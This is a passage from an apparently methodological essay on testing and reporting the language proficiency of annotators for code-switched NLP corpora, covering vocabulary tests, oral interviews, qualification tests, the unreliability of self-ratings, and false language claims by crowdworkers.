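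Tomoschuk and colleagues checked the MINT against spoken interviews with 52 Spanish-English and 62 Chinese-English bilinguals. The correlation was 0.47 for English and 0.72 for their other language, and they found no sign that the relation differed between the two groups. This is decent support for a test of single words, though they acknowledge that it does not cover grammar.

Another drawback for annotators is that the MINT tests whether people can produce words. Some bilinguals, often the children of immigrants, understand far more than they can say. They could score badly on the test and still read tweets without trouble.

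### Talking to an examiner

In an oral proficiency interview, a trained tester holds a structured conversation with someone to find the limit of what they can say. The best-known version is run by ACTFL, the American Council on the Teaching of Foreign Languages. It assesses spoken proficiency, which ACTFL's *Oral Proficiency Interview Familiarization Guide* (2024) defines as the ability to speak effectively and appropriately in new, unrehearsed situations. The scale has five major levels: Novice, Intermediate, Advanced, Superior and Distinguished. Each level includes the abilities of those below it. The tester moves from simple description to harder tasks such as narrating and hypothesising, and a second certified tester also rates the recording.

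In the computer version of ACTFL's oral interview, an on-screen character called Ava asks the questions and a human rater scores the recorded answers. ACTFL's *Oral Proficiency Interview* page gives an average length of 20 to 40 minutes, and the scale stops at Superior.

Research teams often use a shorter assessment. In the Basque study, a single linguist interviewed each person for five minutes per language and gave a mark from 1 to 5. All 650 participants got 5 for Spanish, and more than half got 5 for Basque. Within that upper half of the sample, scores on the Basque naming test ranged from 57 to the maximum of 65. A short interview with a five-point scale can identify people who struggle, but it doesn't separate good speakers from very good ones. With only one rater per person, nobody can calculate agreement between raters.

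### Gap-filling tests and the CEFR scale

In a cloze test, the examiner removes whole words from a passage and the reader restores them. In a C-test, the examiner removes the second half of every second word, as in "The tr… was la… so th… walked ho…". Both tests are written, and filling the gaps takes vocabulary, grammar and a sense of where the sentence is going. Because one total covers all three, the examiner can't tell which one caused a reader's mistakes.

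Like NLP researchers, many researchers who study language learning describe people's proficiency without testing it. *The LexTALE as a measure of L2 global proficiency* (Puig-Mayenco, Chaouch-Orozco et al., 2023) cites a 2022 review of 500 language-learning studies. About 91% reported the learners' level, but only 42% of those measured it independently. Standardised tests accounted for 18%, C-tests for 8.5%, vocabulary tests for 7% and oral tests for 3.4%.

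Many examinations report their results on the Common European Framework of Reference for Languages (CEFR), a Council of Europe scale with six levels, A1 (beginner), A2, B1, B2, C1 and C2. The framework describes the levels but has no test of its own, so what "C1" means for a particular person depends on which examination they took.

The Quick Placement Test, which universities use to sort students into English classes, has 60 multiple-choice questions on reading, vocabulary and grammar. Some test fine distinctions, such as those between "mostly", "chiefly", "greatly" and "widely". A score of 30 to 47 corresponds to B1 or B2, and 48 to 60 to C1 or C2. The test doesn't cover listening, speaking or writing, so a person can score at C1 without showing that they can follow a conversation.

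TOEIC, a commercial English exam widely used in Korea, tests reading and listening. Among Korean students with scores on both TOEIC and the Quick Placement Test, the two scores had a correlation of only 0.43. The researchers had recruited these students based on self-reported TOEIC scores and later asked for certificates, which 70 of the 87 students sent. The other 17 may have lost theirs, but a reported test score is still the annotator's own claim until someone checks the certificate.

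Writing exams reward a particular kind of language. Owen, Shrestha and Bax applied 110 automatic measures to candidates' texts from Aptis, a CEFR-linked British Council writing test. Twenty-six of the measures differed between every pair of adjacent levels, including text length and the number of words with more than two syllables. These are reasonable signs of progress in a learner's essay, but they have little to do with understanding informal text such as "pa ke juege mex".

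### Sixty yes-or-no decisions

LexTALE, the Lexical Test for Advanced Learners of English, is the shortest of the common tests. Participants see 60 strings of letters one at a time and decide whether each is an English word. Forty are real words, such as "scornful" and "ablaze", and 20 are plausible made-up words, such as "mensible" and "rebondicate". Participants have no time limit and are told to answer "no" when in doubt.

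The score is the average of two percentages:

score = (% of words correct + % of nonwords correct) / 2

With 40 words and 20 nonwords, each word is worth 1.25 points and each nonword 2.5. The reason for averaging is that a plain percentage would reward people who say "yes" too readily. This table works through four sets of answers:

| How the person answers | Words right (of 40) | Nonwords right (of 20) | Plain share right | LexTALE score |
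|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" to everything | 40 | 0 | 66.7% | 50 |
| "No" to everything | 0 | 20 | 33.3% | 50 |
| Knows 30 words, says "no" to the rest | 30 | 20 | 83.3% | 87.5 |
| Knows 30 words, says "yes" to half of the rest | 35 | 10 | 75.0% | 68.75 |

Someone who answers "yes" throughout gets two-thirds of the answers right but scores 50, the same as someone who answers "no" throughout. A score of 50 is therefore no evidence of knowledge, and a paper that reports a score of 60 without explaining this will mislead readers who take 60 for a pass.

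The two people in the last two rows know the same 30 words, but their scores differ by almost 19 points because one of them guesses. In the study that introduced LexTALE, Korean students accepted nonwords much more often than Dutch students did, after reading the same instructions in their own languages. Some of the gap between the two groups' scores may therefore come from a difference in willingness to guess.

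Recognising a word also takes less knowledge than understanding it. *Assessing partial errors via analog gaming keyboards in response conflict tasks*, a psychology experiment that screened participants with LexTALE, describes instructions to answer "yes" to a familiar word even without knowing its meaning.

#### How well it stands in for general proficiency

LexTALE's developers found that its scores correlated with Quick Placement Test scores at 0.60 for 72 Dutch students but only about 0.30 for 87 Koreans. Puig-Mayenco and colleagues repeated the comparison with larger groups and found correlations of 0.36 for Chinese speakers and 0.26 for Spanish speakers. The two tests therefore shared about 13% of their variance in the Chinese group and 7% in the Spanish group.

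They conclude that LexTALE is not a reliable measure of general proficiency for intermediate learners, although 89% of the studies that used it included people below advanced level. Their evidence for this is mixed. Among intermediate Chinese speakers, the correlation was 0.12, which was not statistically significant. Among intermediate Spanish speakers it was 0.31, higher than the 0.25 for advanced ones, though that group had only 57 people. Dividing people into narrow bands by one test also tends to lower its correlation with any other test, because scores vary less within a band. The weak correlations for the whole groups are the stronger reason for caution.

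Using a cutoff score to hire annotators can exclude many proficient people. In the Dutch group, 34 of 72 students reached the advanced level on the Quick Placement Test. Requiring the matching LexTALE score of 80.5 would have selected 24 students, 20 of them advanced, and rejected the other 14 advanced students. Such losses are tolerable when there are plenty of applicants, but not when a project has found only three people who read the language.

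Similar tests exist for other languages, but they are not all scored the same way. IIT Kanpur's *How we scored* describes a Hindi test of 60 words and 30 nonwords that uses the averaging formula and also calculates a second kind of score. Gorilla's *lextPT*, a Portuguese test on a platform for online experiments, subtracts twice the number of "yes" answers to nonwords from the number of "yes" answers to words. On a test with 60 words and 30 nonwords, a person who always answered "yes" would get 50 under the averaging formula and 0 under the Portuguese one, so a paper that gives a score should also give the formula.

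### Tests built from the annotation task

In a qualification test, candidates do a sample of the work. The researchers choose some items, agree on the right labels in advance, and admit the candidates whose answers match enough of those labels. The hand-made quiz in *CodeSwitch-Reddit* was a test of this general kind.

General tests and qualification tests measure different things, and people can do well on one and badly on the other. *The ZuCo benchmark on cross-subject reading task classification* describes a corpus of brain and eye-movement recordings from people reading English. It lists each reader's age, gender and LexTALE score, along with their results on comprehension questions and on a task of labelling relations in sentences. One reader scored 93.75 on LexTALE and 91.3% on the comprehension questions, but only 56.9% on the labelling task. Another scored 82.5 on LexTALE and 90%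 on the labelling task. The first reader clearly knew English, so the low labelling score was probably due to the task or its instructions.

The main advantage of a qualification test is that it covers the skill, the kind of text and the guidelines that the annotation task involves. It can also include slang or code-switching that no published test contains. However, a low score is hard to interpret, because a fluent reader may fail after misunderstanding the guidelines. For subjective labels such as sentiment, a test can also select people who share the researchers' opinions. And if the researchers misread an item when they prepared the answers, candidates who read it correctly lose a point.

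The number of items affects how well a test screens out people who guess. If each item has three possible labels, 56% of guessers would pass a check that requires one right answer out of two, like the one in the Spanish-English half of SentiMix. Only about one in 300 would pass a check that requires eight out of ten.

Ten items are too few to separate adequate annotators from weak ones. Someone who would label 70% of all items correctly has a 38% chance of getting at least eight out of ten. On a 40-item test with the same 80% pass mark, that chance falls to 11%, and an annotator who would label 90% correctly passes 98% of the time.

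### Where the tests fail

Most published tests use the standard form of a language. The Spanish version of LexTALE mixes real Spanish words with invented ones, and the real words would not include "ke", the texting form of "que", which readers of Spanish-English tweets need to know. Annotators of Moroccan Arabic might similarly do badly on a test of Modern Standard Arabic and still read the posts perfectly well. It is worse for the corpus when a well-educated reader from another country passes the test, because that reader could then misread many of the jokes.

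In the Basque study, 54% of participants said they used standard Basque, 38% the Gipuzkoan dialect and most of the rest another dialect. It is hard to check whether dialect speakers were at a disadvantage, because the description of the public data files lists age, gender, education and handedness but not dialect. The Portuguese test was at least designed to deal with this problem by covering different varieties of the language.

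Tests also transfer poorly between languages. *Self-ratings of spoken language dominance* (Gollan, Weissberger and colleagues, 2011) found that the Boston Naming Test, an older picture test designed for monolinguals, underestimated bilinguals' ability in Spanish. A project that translates an English test into Tamil without further checks runs the same risk.

For many languages no suitable test exists. NACC's version of the *Multilingual Naming Test* (MINT), which US Alzheimer's researchers use, is for speakers of English, Spanish, Mandarin and Hebrew. Yes/no vocabulary tests exist for more languages, including Basque, Hindi, Malay and, in *LexCHI*, Chinese. But the organisers of the Guarani-Spanish competition could have used the MINT to test only their annotators' Spanish, not their Guarani.

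A small team can build a vocabulary test. LexTALE was developed by trying 240 existing items on 18 people and keeping the ones that best separated strong scorers from weak ones. The Basque version was developed with three linguists, and its 75 items were chosen after testing a larger set. Showing that scores reflect anything beyond vocabulary requires testing far more people.

There are hardly any tests of code-switching ability. Apart from qualification tests, the instruments described above examine one language at a time, and scoring well in both languages doesn't show that someone understands how they combine. Researchers who do measure code-switching generally ask how often people do it. Kałamała, Senderecka and Wodniecka (2021), in *On the multidimensionality of bilingualism and the unique role of language use*, gave 171 Polish-English bilinguals questionnaires about mixing languages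 at home, at work, at school and in their free time. Someone who mixes languages every day probably reads mixed text well, but these questionnaires don't test comprehension, and a person who switches between Spanish and English in San Diego could still miss things in tweets from Miami. For now, the closest to a direct measure is a qualification test made of real code-switched examples from the same region as the corpus.

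#### Help from a chatbot

Many annotators work remotely and can get help on a language test. Machine translation lets them follow a passage they cannot read, and a chatbot can fill the gaps in a C-test, answer grammar questions and label the sample tweets in a qualification test. LexTALE is the easiest to cheat on, because its developers published all 60 items with the correct answers. Their only safeguard was to ask people not to use a dictionary.

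It is difficult to know how many annotators cheat with chatbots, since a chatbot's good answers look much like a person's. The risk should be lower for languages that chatbots handle badly, which tend to be the ones with no published tests.

A time limit makes it slightly harder to look up answers during an online test. In *Cognitive and linguistic abilities and perceptual restoration of missing speech*, participants took LexTALE online with two seconds for each item, and late answers counted as wrong. That leaves almost no time to type a word into another window, though it would not stop software that reads the screen. Because the original test is untimed, the scores are not comparable with published ones.

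Supervision is a better safeguard. In the Basque study, people took the vocabulary tests online but came to the laboratory for the naming test and the interview. A remote project could supervise tests by video call and ask candidates to explain a few of their labels aloud. If someone does far worse on the call than in the unsupervised test, the researchers should worry about that person's labels too, because someone who used a chatbot to pass the test may well use one to annotate.

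### The cost in minutes

The obvious objection is that testing annotators takes too long and costs too much. For the short tests, the time is modest:

| Instrument | What it tests | Time per language |
|---|---|---|
| LexTALE | Recognising written words | 3.5 minutes on average |
| Short research interview (de Bruin and colleagues) | Speaking | 5 minutes |
| Naming 65 pictures (de Bruin and colleagues) | Producing single words | About 10 minutes |
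| Quick Placement Test | Reading, vocabulary, grammar | 15 minutes on average in one online study; Puig-Mayenco and colleagues estimate 30 to 40 |
| ACTFL interview by computer | Speaking | 20 to 40 minutes |

Naming tests can be quicker still. Garcia, in *The MINT Sprint*, found that having people name the pictures under time pressure saved time without significantly harming the assessment of proficiency. Only the computer interview has a notable price, which Wyoming Department of Health's *Speaking Assessments* (2020) listed as $60, or $70 with official certification. The usual language background questionnaires take ten minutes or more, according to Neveu and Gollan.

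For example, the Singapore corpus of Haber and colleagues has three labels for each of 15,000 comments, or 45,000 judgments. If each judgment took ten seconds, which is a guess, the labeling took 125 hours. Giving all 14 annotators a yes/no test, a naming test and a short interview in English, Malay and Indonesian would take about 13 hours, if suitable tests existed. The yes/no tests alone would take two and a half hours.

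The objection is stronger for crowdsourcing. If hundreds of workers label ten tweets each, even a four-minute test could take longer than the labelling. In that case it makes more sense to test fewer people and give each of them more to label.

### From "fluent" to a usable statement

Here is the kind of sentence that many papers contain, followed by an invented replacement.

Before:

> Two annotators fluent in Hindi and English labelled the tweets.

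After:

> Two annotators labelled the tweets. Both grew up in Delhi and say they read mixed Hindi and English online every day. Before labelling, they took two yes/no vocabulary tests on a supervised video call: LexTALE for English, scoring 86.25 and 91.25, and the IIT Kanpur test for Hindi, scoring 91.7 and 95.8. All four scores are averaged accuracy, where answering "yes" to every item scores 50. They then labelled 40 Hindi-English tweets from Delhi, written in Roman letters. Two of us had already agreed on the answers. The annotators matched 34 and 37 of them, and the pass mark was 32. We did not test listening, speaking or writing.

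The longer version lists the tests used, the range of scores, the language variety and the skills tested, and it marks the one statement that is self-reported by the annotators. It is about 110 words long and would fit in an appendix. For Guarani, or any other language without a published vocabulary test, researchers could leave out the vocabulary score, say why, and still report the labelling test and the source of its examples.

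## Why people's ratings of their own language skill are unreliable

The two invented annotators from Delhi say that they read mixed Hindi and English online every day, and the reader has no other evidence of this. Many projects also rely only on what annotators say about themselves. Asking is easy, and an annotator can answer in seconds by picking a number from 1 to 5 or ticking "fluent" on a sign-up form.

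Annotators may misjudge their own language skill, or they may overstate it to get the work. Better questions can help honest annotators rate themselves, but they don't stop anyone from lying.

### How closely ratings follow test scores

The broadest evidence on honest misjudgment comes from *A meta-analysis of self-assessment and language performance in language testing and assessment* (Li and Zhang, 2021), which pools the results of 67 studies, with 97 separate samples and more than 68,500 people. The correlation between people's assessments of their own language skill and their measured performance was 0.466.

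Squaring that figure gives 0.22, so self-assessments account for about 22% of the variation in performance. For someone choosing annotators, a more useful question is how often a person who claims to be better than most really is. If ratings and test scores together follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the share of people rating themselves above the median who also test above it is

share = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

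where r is the correlation and arcsin(r) is the angle, in radians, whose sine is r. For r = 0.466 the angle is 0.485, and 0.485 / π is 0.154, so the share is about 65%. Picking people at random would give 50%.

The formula follows from geometry. Each person can be drawn as a point on a plane, with the axes scaled so that the points spread evenly in every direction from the centre. The people who rate themselves above the median fill one half of the plane, and those who test above the median fill another half. The angle between the two halves depends on the correlation. With no correlation, the angle is 90° and the halves overlap across 90 of their 180 degrees, or 50%. At a correlation of 0.466, the angle is about 62° and the overlap is 118 of 180 degrees, or 65%.

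Ratings on a five-point scale are too lumpy to follow a bell curve exactly, so the result is approximate. It still allows a rough comparison with other correlations:

| What is compared | Correlation | Shared variation | Above the median on one who are above it on the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-evaluation and performance in many fields (average of 22 meta-analyses) | 0.29 | 8% | 59% |
| Self-assessed and measured language skill (Li and Zhang) | 0.466 | 22% | 65% |
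| Interview and naming test, English (de Bruin and colleagues) | 0.73 | 53% | 76% |

The first row comes from a 2014 synthesis by Zell and Krizan, which Tomoschuk and colleagues cite. People seem to judge their language skills better than their abilities in general, perhaps because they regularly find in conversation that there are things they can't say. But scores from two short tests of the same people agree much more closely than a self-rating and a test score do.

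Li and Zhang also found that correlations were higher or lower depending on training, the kind of criteria people received for judging themselves, the number of questions and the reliability of the questionnaire. The number of points on the scale did not matter, so a project gains nothing by replacing a five-point scale with a ten-point one. The language skill people assessed and the type of test used for comparison also made no significant difference.

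Better questions raised the correlation only modestly. It was about 0.49 when people judged themselves on tasks from their own lives or against a written scoring guide, and 0.52 when a computer chose later questions according to earlier answers. A correlation of 0.52 corresponds to only 27% of the variation.

### A pool that researchers have already screened

Researchers usually admit only annotators who claim to be good at the language. Self-ratings vary less within such a group than among everyone who has studied the language, which weakens their correlation with skill, just as tests correlate less among learners of similar ability.

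If the relation between ratings and scores is a straight line with even scatter around it, a standard formula gives the correlation after screening:

r′ = r·u / √(1 − r² + r²·u²)

Here u is the spread (standard deviation) of ratings among the people admitted, divided by the spread among everyone who applied. Starting from r = 0.466 and a normal distribution:

| Who is admitted | u | Correlation within the group | Shared variation |
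|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1 | 0.47 | 22% |
| The half with the highest ratings | 0.60 | 0.30 | 9% |
| The quarter with the highest ratings | 0.49 | 0.25 | 6% |

Screening on ratings is still better than no screening. In this example, the top-rated quarter would score on average about 0.6 standard deviations above the whole pool. But among those admitted, ratings are little help in identifying the strongest reader.

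*In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), a study of how people differ in judging whether a statement follows from a text or an image, shows how narrow the range of self-ratings can be. The 21 annotators, most of them not native speakers of English, rated their English on a six-point scale. For reading, the mean was 5.71 and nobody chose anything below 5, so 15 people chose 6 and six chose 5. Ratings with only two values can hardly rank 21 people. The researchers consider self-reports a generally appropriate approximation. These annotators, many of them master's students, probably did read English well, but the ratings would look much the same if three or four of them did not.

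Ratings also cluster at the top when the task needs a skill that the question doesn't mention. *Cost Analysis of Human-corrected Transcription for Predominately Oral Languages* (2025) reports on ten people who transcribed Bambara, a language of Mali. The nine who answered an anonymous survey all rated their proficiency as 4 or 5 out of 5. Yet six of the nine had been studying Bambara for less than three years, and three of those six had been working on their literacy in it for less than a year. They may have spoken Bambara since childhood and honestly rated their speech. But transcribers also have to spell, and someone who has been writing a language for less than a year may understand a recording very well and still write it down poorly.

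### When a seven is not a seven

Even widely spread ratings are hard to use if different groups mean different things by the same number. Tomoschuk and colleagues tested this with data from bilingual undergraduates at the University of California, San Diego. The main comparison covered 992 Spanish-English and 223 Chinese-English bilinguals. They rated their speaking, reading, writing and listening in each language from 1 ("almost none") to 7 ("like a native speaker"), and named the 68 pictures of the Multilingual Naming Test in both languages.

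The researchers then compared students who had given their speaking the same rating. These are the average numbers of pictures they named in Chinese or Spanish:

| Self-rated speaking | Chinese-English bilinguals, in Chinese | Spanish-English bilinguals, in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 59.0 | 50.9 |
| 3 | 30.1 | 42.1 |

Among students who rated themselves 7, the Chinese speakers named about eight more pictures than the Spanish speakers, but among those who rated themselves 3, the Chinese speakers named 12 fewer. Going from 3 to 7 therefore corresponds to about 29 more pictures in Chinese but only nine in Spanish, so no fixed correction, such as subtracting one point from every Spanish speaker's rating, would make the two groups comparable. The results at the low end are less certain because few students, particularly Chinese speakers, rated themselves 3.

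Two findings count against the objection that the test simply works differently in Chinese and in Spanish. When the researchers checked the naming test against spoken interviews, they found no such difference, although with only 114 people they could have missed a moderate one. Even in English, where everyone took the same test, Spanish-English students at every rating below the top named more pictures than Chinese-English students with the same rating.

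#### Whom people compare themselves with

Tomoschuk and colleagues suggest that people judge themselves against those around them. To explore this, they compared three groups of Chinese speakers at the same university:

- 144 students who had moved to the United States fairly recently, at an average age of 15.5
- the 223 Chinese-English bilinguals from the main comparison
- 90 students who grew up in the United States with at least one parent who exposed them to Chinese

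Among people who gave themselves the same rating, the recent immigrants named the most pictures in Chinese and the students raised in the United States named the fewest. The immigrants may have been comparing themselves with friends and family in China, while a student who grew up in California may have chosen a 6 because their classmates knew no Chinese at all.

This is an interpretation, since nobody asked the students whom they had in mind. However, Neveu and Gollan found a similar pattern in older people. Among 36 English-dominant and 32 Spanish-dominant bilinguals, the Spanish-dominant ones rated themselves more strictly at the same measured level.

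A cutoff on self-rated skill can therefore favour the wrong applicants for annotation work. If a project recruits in both Taipei and Los Angeles and takes everyone who rates their Mandarin at 6 or above, it may reject a reader in Taipei who rates their skill modestly and admit a weaker one from Los Angeles, even though both answered the question honestly as they understood it.

#### People who call themselves balanced

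Bilinguals are better at judging which of their languages is stronger than at rating their skill in either one. Tomoschuk and colleagues compared the difference between each student's ratings in the two languages with the difference between their naming scores. These differences matched better than the ratings and scores for either language alone, and in the Chinese-English group the correlation reached 0.87. It dropped to 0.50 when the researchers ignored which language was ahead and compared only the size of the gap, so the students were much less accurate about how much stronger one language was.

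The main exception was a group of 162 Spanish-English students whom the researchers counted as balanced because their average self-ratings were equal in both languages. Of these students, 59.2% named at least 10% more pictures in one language than in the other. At a stricter 5% threshold, 77.8% were unbalanced, most of them with higher scores in English. On average, the students rated their speaking at 6.55 in English and 6.57 in Spanish, but they named 59.6 pictures in English and 50.8 in Spanish.

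These percentages may be too high. Even the students who rated Spanish as their stronger language named more pictures in English (56.5 against 53.8). Many of them may also have misjudged which language was stronger, which is plausible after years of schooling in English. Or the pictures may be slightly harder to name in Spanish, in which case some of the "unbalanced" students were balanced after all. The study's data are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

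Annotators of code-switched text often claim to be equally fluent in both languages, since researchers naturally ask for people who are. An annotator who overestimates their Spanish will be weakest on tweets that are mostly Spanish, such as one with only two English words.

#### What happens when researchers match groups by rating

Tomoschuk and colleagues also simulated a typical experiment. They gave each student an invented response time based only on the student's naming score in Spanish or Chinese and random noise, with higher scores giving faster times. Then they drew 40 students from each population, compared the average times, and repeated this 10,000 times. Any difference between the groups could come only from skill or chance.

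When the researchers drew only students who had rated their speaking at 7, the two groups differed significantly in 89.1% of the draws. Anyone relying on those ratings would have thought the groups equally proficient and looked for another cause for the difference. When the researchers instead selected students who scored at least 75% on naming, the groups still differed in 68.3% of the draws. Only a cutoff of 88% brought the figure down to 4.9%, about what chance would produce.

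The simulation favours the naming test by design, because the invented times come from naming scores. It also shows that a lenient test cutoff is a weak safeguard. The same difficulty arises when comparing, for example, agreement among Hindi annotators with agreement among Tamil annotators. If both groups rated themselves 5 out of 5 and the Tamil labels agree less, the task may be harder in Tamil, or the Tamil annotators may have had a lower standard for a 5.

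### A hard test lowers the rating

The same person can also give different ratings within half an hour. Segal and Neveu (2026), in *Self-rated language proficiency as a context-dependent judgment*, recruited 186 people online who grew up in Israel with Hebrew and learned English later, mostly at school. Participants rated their speaking, comprehension, reading and writing in both languages from 1 to 7. Each then took one of four short vocabulary tests, chosen at random, and rated both languages again.

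The tests had ten words each, in Hebrew or English, and the participant picked the meaning of each word from four options. In earlier trials, more than 85% of people had known the easy words, and between 32% and 55% had known the hard ones. Average ratings before and after were:

| Test taken | Hebrew rating | English rating |
|---|---|---|
| Easy Hebrew words | 6.7 → 6.6 | 4.8 → 4.8 |
| Hard Hebrew words | 6.8 → 6.5 | 5.0 → 4.8 |
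| Easy English words | 6.8 → 6.7 | 4.8 → 4.8 |
| Hard English words | 6.8 → 6.7 | 5.2 → 4.5 |

The clearest change came after the hard English words, when people lowered their English rating by 0.7 points. Hard Hebrew words lowered both ratings, which is more surprising because Hebrew was their native language. The top of the scale meant the level of an educated native speaker, and ten unfamiliar words made some people less sure of their Hebrew. Easy words had no significant effect on either rating.

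Politeness may explain part of the drop. The researchers asked people to rate themselves again right after the test and told them they could change their answer. Someone who has just missed six words out of ten may feel that repeating a self-rating of 6 would look foolish. Segal and Neveu also note that they did not check whether the effect lasts until the next day.

Whatever the cause, it matters whether a sign-up procedure asks people to rate themselves before or after a test. A project that admits people with a rating of 5 or more would have accepted the average participant in the last group before the test and rejected the same person afterwards. This is compatible with Li and Zhang's finding that the order of assessment made no significant difference to the correlation. If everyone lowers their rating by a similar amount, the ranking and the correlation stay about the same, but fewer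 people pass a fixed cutoff.

Segal and Neveu found that ratings given after the test followed vocabulary scores more closely than ratings given before it in two of the four groups, and about equally well in the other two. This may be a reason to ask later, but they caution that the effect could be specific to the test people had just taken. A paper that reports self-ratings should at least say when the annotators gave them.

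People are also worse at rating their skill in the language they know best. Segal and Neveu cite an earlier study by Gollan and colleagues of young Spanish-English bilinguals, in which ratings correlated with performance at 0.28 to 0.50 in English, their stronger language, and 0.43 to 0.52 in Spanish. They also cite a 2024 study of 62 French-English bilinguals, in which people gave their first language the top rating regardless of their vocabulary test scores. Annotators usually label in their best language, where self-ratings are least informative.

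### The case for self-ratings

However, in 2007 Marian, Blumenfeld and Kaushanskaya compared self-ratings with eight measures of language skill and concluded that self-ratings are "an effective, efficient, valid, and reliable tool". All 24 correlations for the second language were significant, ranging from 0.29 to 0.74 with a mean of 0.59, according to *Other Language Proficiency Predicts Unique Variance in Verbal Fluency*. Researchers often cite this study to justify asking people to rate themselves. Tomoschuk and colleagues object that its strongest predictor combined self-ratings with estimates of how much people used the language, and that those who cite it tend to leave out the questions about use.

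Researchers at Michigan State University have made the strongest recent case for self-assessment. They object to averaging studies from four decades because modern self-assessments are better designed, and they think many researchers used the wrong statistics.

The researchers used their own self-assessment, which has 50 statements about what a person can do when speaking, in five sets of ten that get harder. For each, the student chooses one of four answers, from "Not yet" to "Yes, I can do this well". A student who gives the top answer to at least eight of the ten goes on to the next set, and anyone else stops. They gave it to 807 university students of Spanish, who then took ACTFL's oral interview by computer.

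The ordinary correlation between the level students reached on the self-assessment and their interview score was 0.50. The researchers preferred a polyserial correlation, which was 0.61. It assumes that people's view of their own skill varies continuously and that the self-assessment groups it into five levels. Grouping loses information and weakens the ordinary correlation, so the polyserial version estimates what the correlation would be without the grouping. In a further analysis, each step up the interview scale multiplied a student's odds of passing any given set by 2.3.

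The correlation of 0.50 is more relevant to someone hiring annotators, who sees only the level an applicant reached, not the statistically estimated continuous self-assessment behind it. At 0.50, about 67% of people above the median on one measure are also above it on the other, compared with about 71% at 0.61.

The design may also have raised the correlation. Students used their self-assessment result to choose among five versions of the interview, each covering part of the scale. Someone who rated themselves low was steered towards the easiest version, which could not give a score above the middle of the scale. The researchers left out four students who were too good for the version they chose and 59 who were not good enough. They don't report how much the design affected the correlation.

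Their recommendations are more cautious than their statistics might suggest. They want teachers to use self-assessment for low-stakes purposes, alongside tests rather than in place of them. They also propose it as a measure of proficiency in research, which is closer to what annotation projects need. But they advise caution with advanced learners, of whom they had few, and annotation projects usually want advanced readers.

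Another way to improve self-reports is to ask about facts. Neveu and Gollan found that self-ratings combined with years of immersion in the language predicted naming scores better than self-ratings alone. Adding people's estimates of the percentage of time they used each language helped little or not at all. Years of immersion are easier to report accurately than skill, since a person only has to remember when they moved.

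An annotation project could combine these findings in a few questions. "How good is your Spanish, from 1 to 5?" lets each annotator decide what the numbers mean. "When a friend from Miami texts you in Spanish and English together, how often do you have to ask what a word means?" describes a specific task, and "How many years have you lived somewhere where most people around you spoke Spanish?" has a factual answer. These questions are untested illustrations, but both lines of research suggest that the last two would work somewhat better than the first.

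Most participants in this research were language learners or university students, so it is uncertain how well the results apply to annotators. Learners get marks and corrections, which probably help them judge their own skill. A person who grew up speaking a language at home and never studied it has had no such feedback. The comparisons above also often used speaking tests, while annotators mostly read. The studies rarely gave people a reason to exaggerate. A student in a psychology experiment gets course credit whatever they answer, but annotators lose the job if they rate themselves too low.

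### Claiming a language to get the work

The first large study of this problem in NLP was *The Language Demographics of Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Pavlick, Post and colleagues, 2014), which examined which languages the site's anonymous workers could speak. The researchers offered paid translation tasks in 100 languages. Each worker stated their native language and country, then translated ten words into English for $0.15. The researchers already knew the translations of two of the ten words, usually from the titles of matching Wikipedia articles, and they located each worker by IP address.

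In all, 5,281 workers took part. The researchers compared workers in countries where people plausibly speak the language with workers elsewhere. These are some of the results, with the share of control words that the average worker got right and the number of workers in brackets:

| Language | Workers in a plausible country | Workers elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.74 (60) | 0.60 (45) |
| Amharic | 0.14 (16) | 0.01 (99) |
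| Hindi | 0.63 (296) | 0.69 (7) |
| Irish | 0.74 (54) | 0.71 (47) |

Amharic is the clearest case. Ninety-nine people outside the countries where Amharic speakers would plausibly live, 70 of them in India, accepted paid work translating from Amharic and got almost nothing right. Some may have honestly marked words as ones they couldn't translate, which the researchers allowed, but they had still accepted work in a language they didn't know.

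The Irish figures look better but probably overstate the workers' skill. Of the 47 workers outside Ireland, Britain and the United States, 36 were in India, where very few people speak Irish, and they did almost as well as workers in those three countries. Pavlick and colleagues thought this implausible and attributed it to online translation tools, even though they had shown the words as images to prevent copying and had already removed the 500 workers whose answers matched Google Translate more than 70% of the time. They could check for such matches in only 51 of the languages, the ones Google covered then.

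Location is a crude check as well. The researchers took their list of plausible countries for each language from *Ethnologue*, a catalogue of the world's languages. The list included India for French, so 62 workers in India counted as being in a French-speaking region. An Amharic speaker who grew up in Addis Ababa and moved to Oslo would fail the check. The study also doesn't show what share of workers lied, since a low score can come from overconfidence as well as dishonesty.

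Pavlick and colleagues recommended restricting tasks to countries where speakers of the language are likely to live, using control questions or a language test instead of relying on workers' own reports, and excluding anyone whose answers were too similar to a translation program's output. The first two still make sense. The third is much less useful now, because a chatbot can word the same translation in many ways, so there is no longer a single output to compare answers with.

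#### Why rare languages attract more false claims

Chandler and Paolacci (2017), in *Lie for a Dime*, ran four studies on Mechanical Turk and found that a substantial number of workers misstated facts about themselves, such as their demographics or the products they owned, to meet a study's requirements. Some did so when the study stated the requirement openly, and others worked it out after a study had turned them away. Chandler and Paolacci warn that impostors can make up a large proportion of the responses when a study recruits from a rare group, so even a small amount of lying can ruin such a study.

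The arithmetic is easy to follow with invented numbers. Suppose 1,000 workers see an advertisement, everyone who reads the language applies, and 5% of the others falsely claim to read it:

| Workers who read the language | Genuine applicants | False applicants | False share of applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 40 | 17% |
| 5% | 50 | 48 | 49% |
| 1% | 10 | 50 | 83% |

In the last row, 95% of the people who don't read the language are honest about it, yet five out of six applicants still can't read it. The risk is therefore much lower for a corpus of Spanish-English tweets than for one of Guarani-Spanish tweets. The languages with the fewest speakers on a platform, where this risk is highest, also tend to have no published test that researchers could use to screen applicants.

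It is harder to find out how many people lie in practice, because liars don't identify themselves. Holly Fernandez Lynch and colleagues estimated this with a randomised survey experiment. They paid a control group whatever its members answered and told the other groups that only people with a recent flu vaccination could take part. Penn Medicine explains that if everyone were honest, the groups should have reported about the same vaccination rate. In the control group, 52.2% reported a vaccination, and the rate was higher in the groups where payment depended on it. Langkammer, writing for the Penn Memory Center, reports that between 10.5% and 22.8% of participants falsely claimed to meet the requirement.

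Penn LDI's *Payment, Lying, and Research Eligibility* reports that the amount offered ($5, $10 or $20) made no difference to how often people lied, so paying annotators less probably won't make them more honest. Lying about speaking a language may be easier or harder than lying about a vaccination, since a later task can expose a false language claim, so the study's percentages can't be applied directly to annotators.

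#### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

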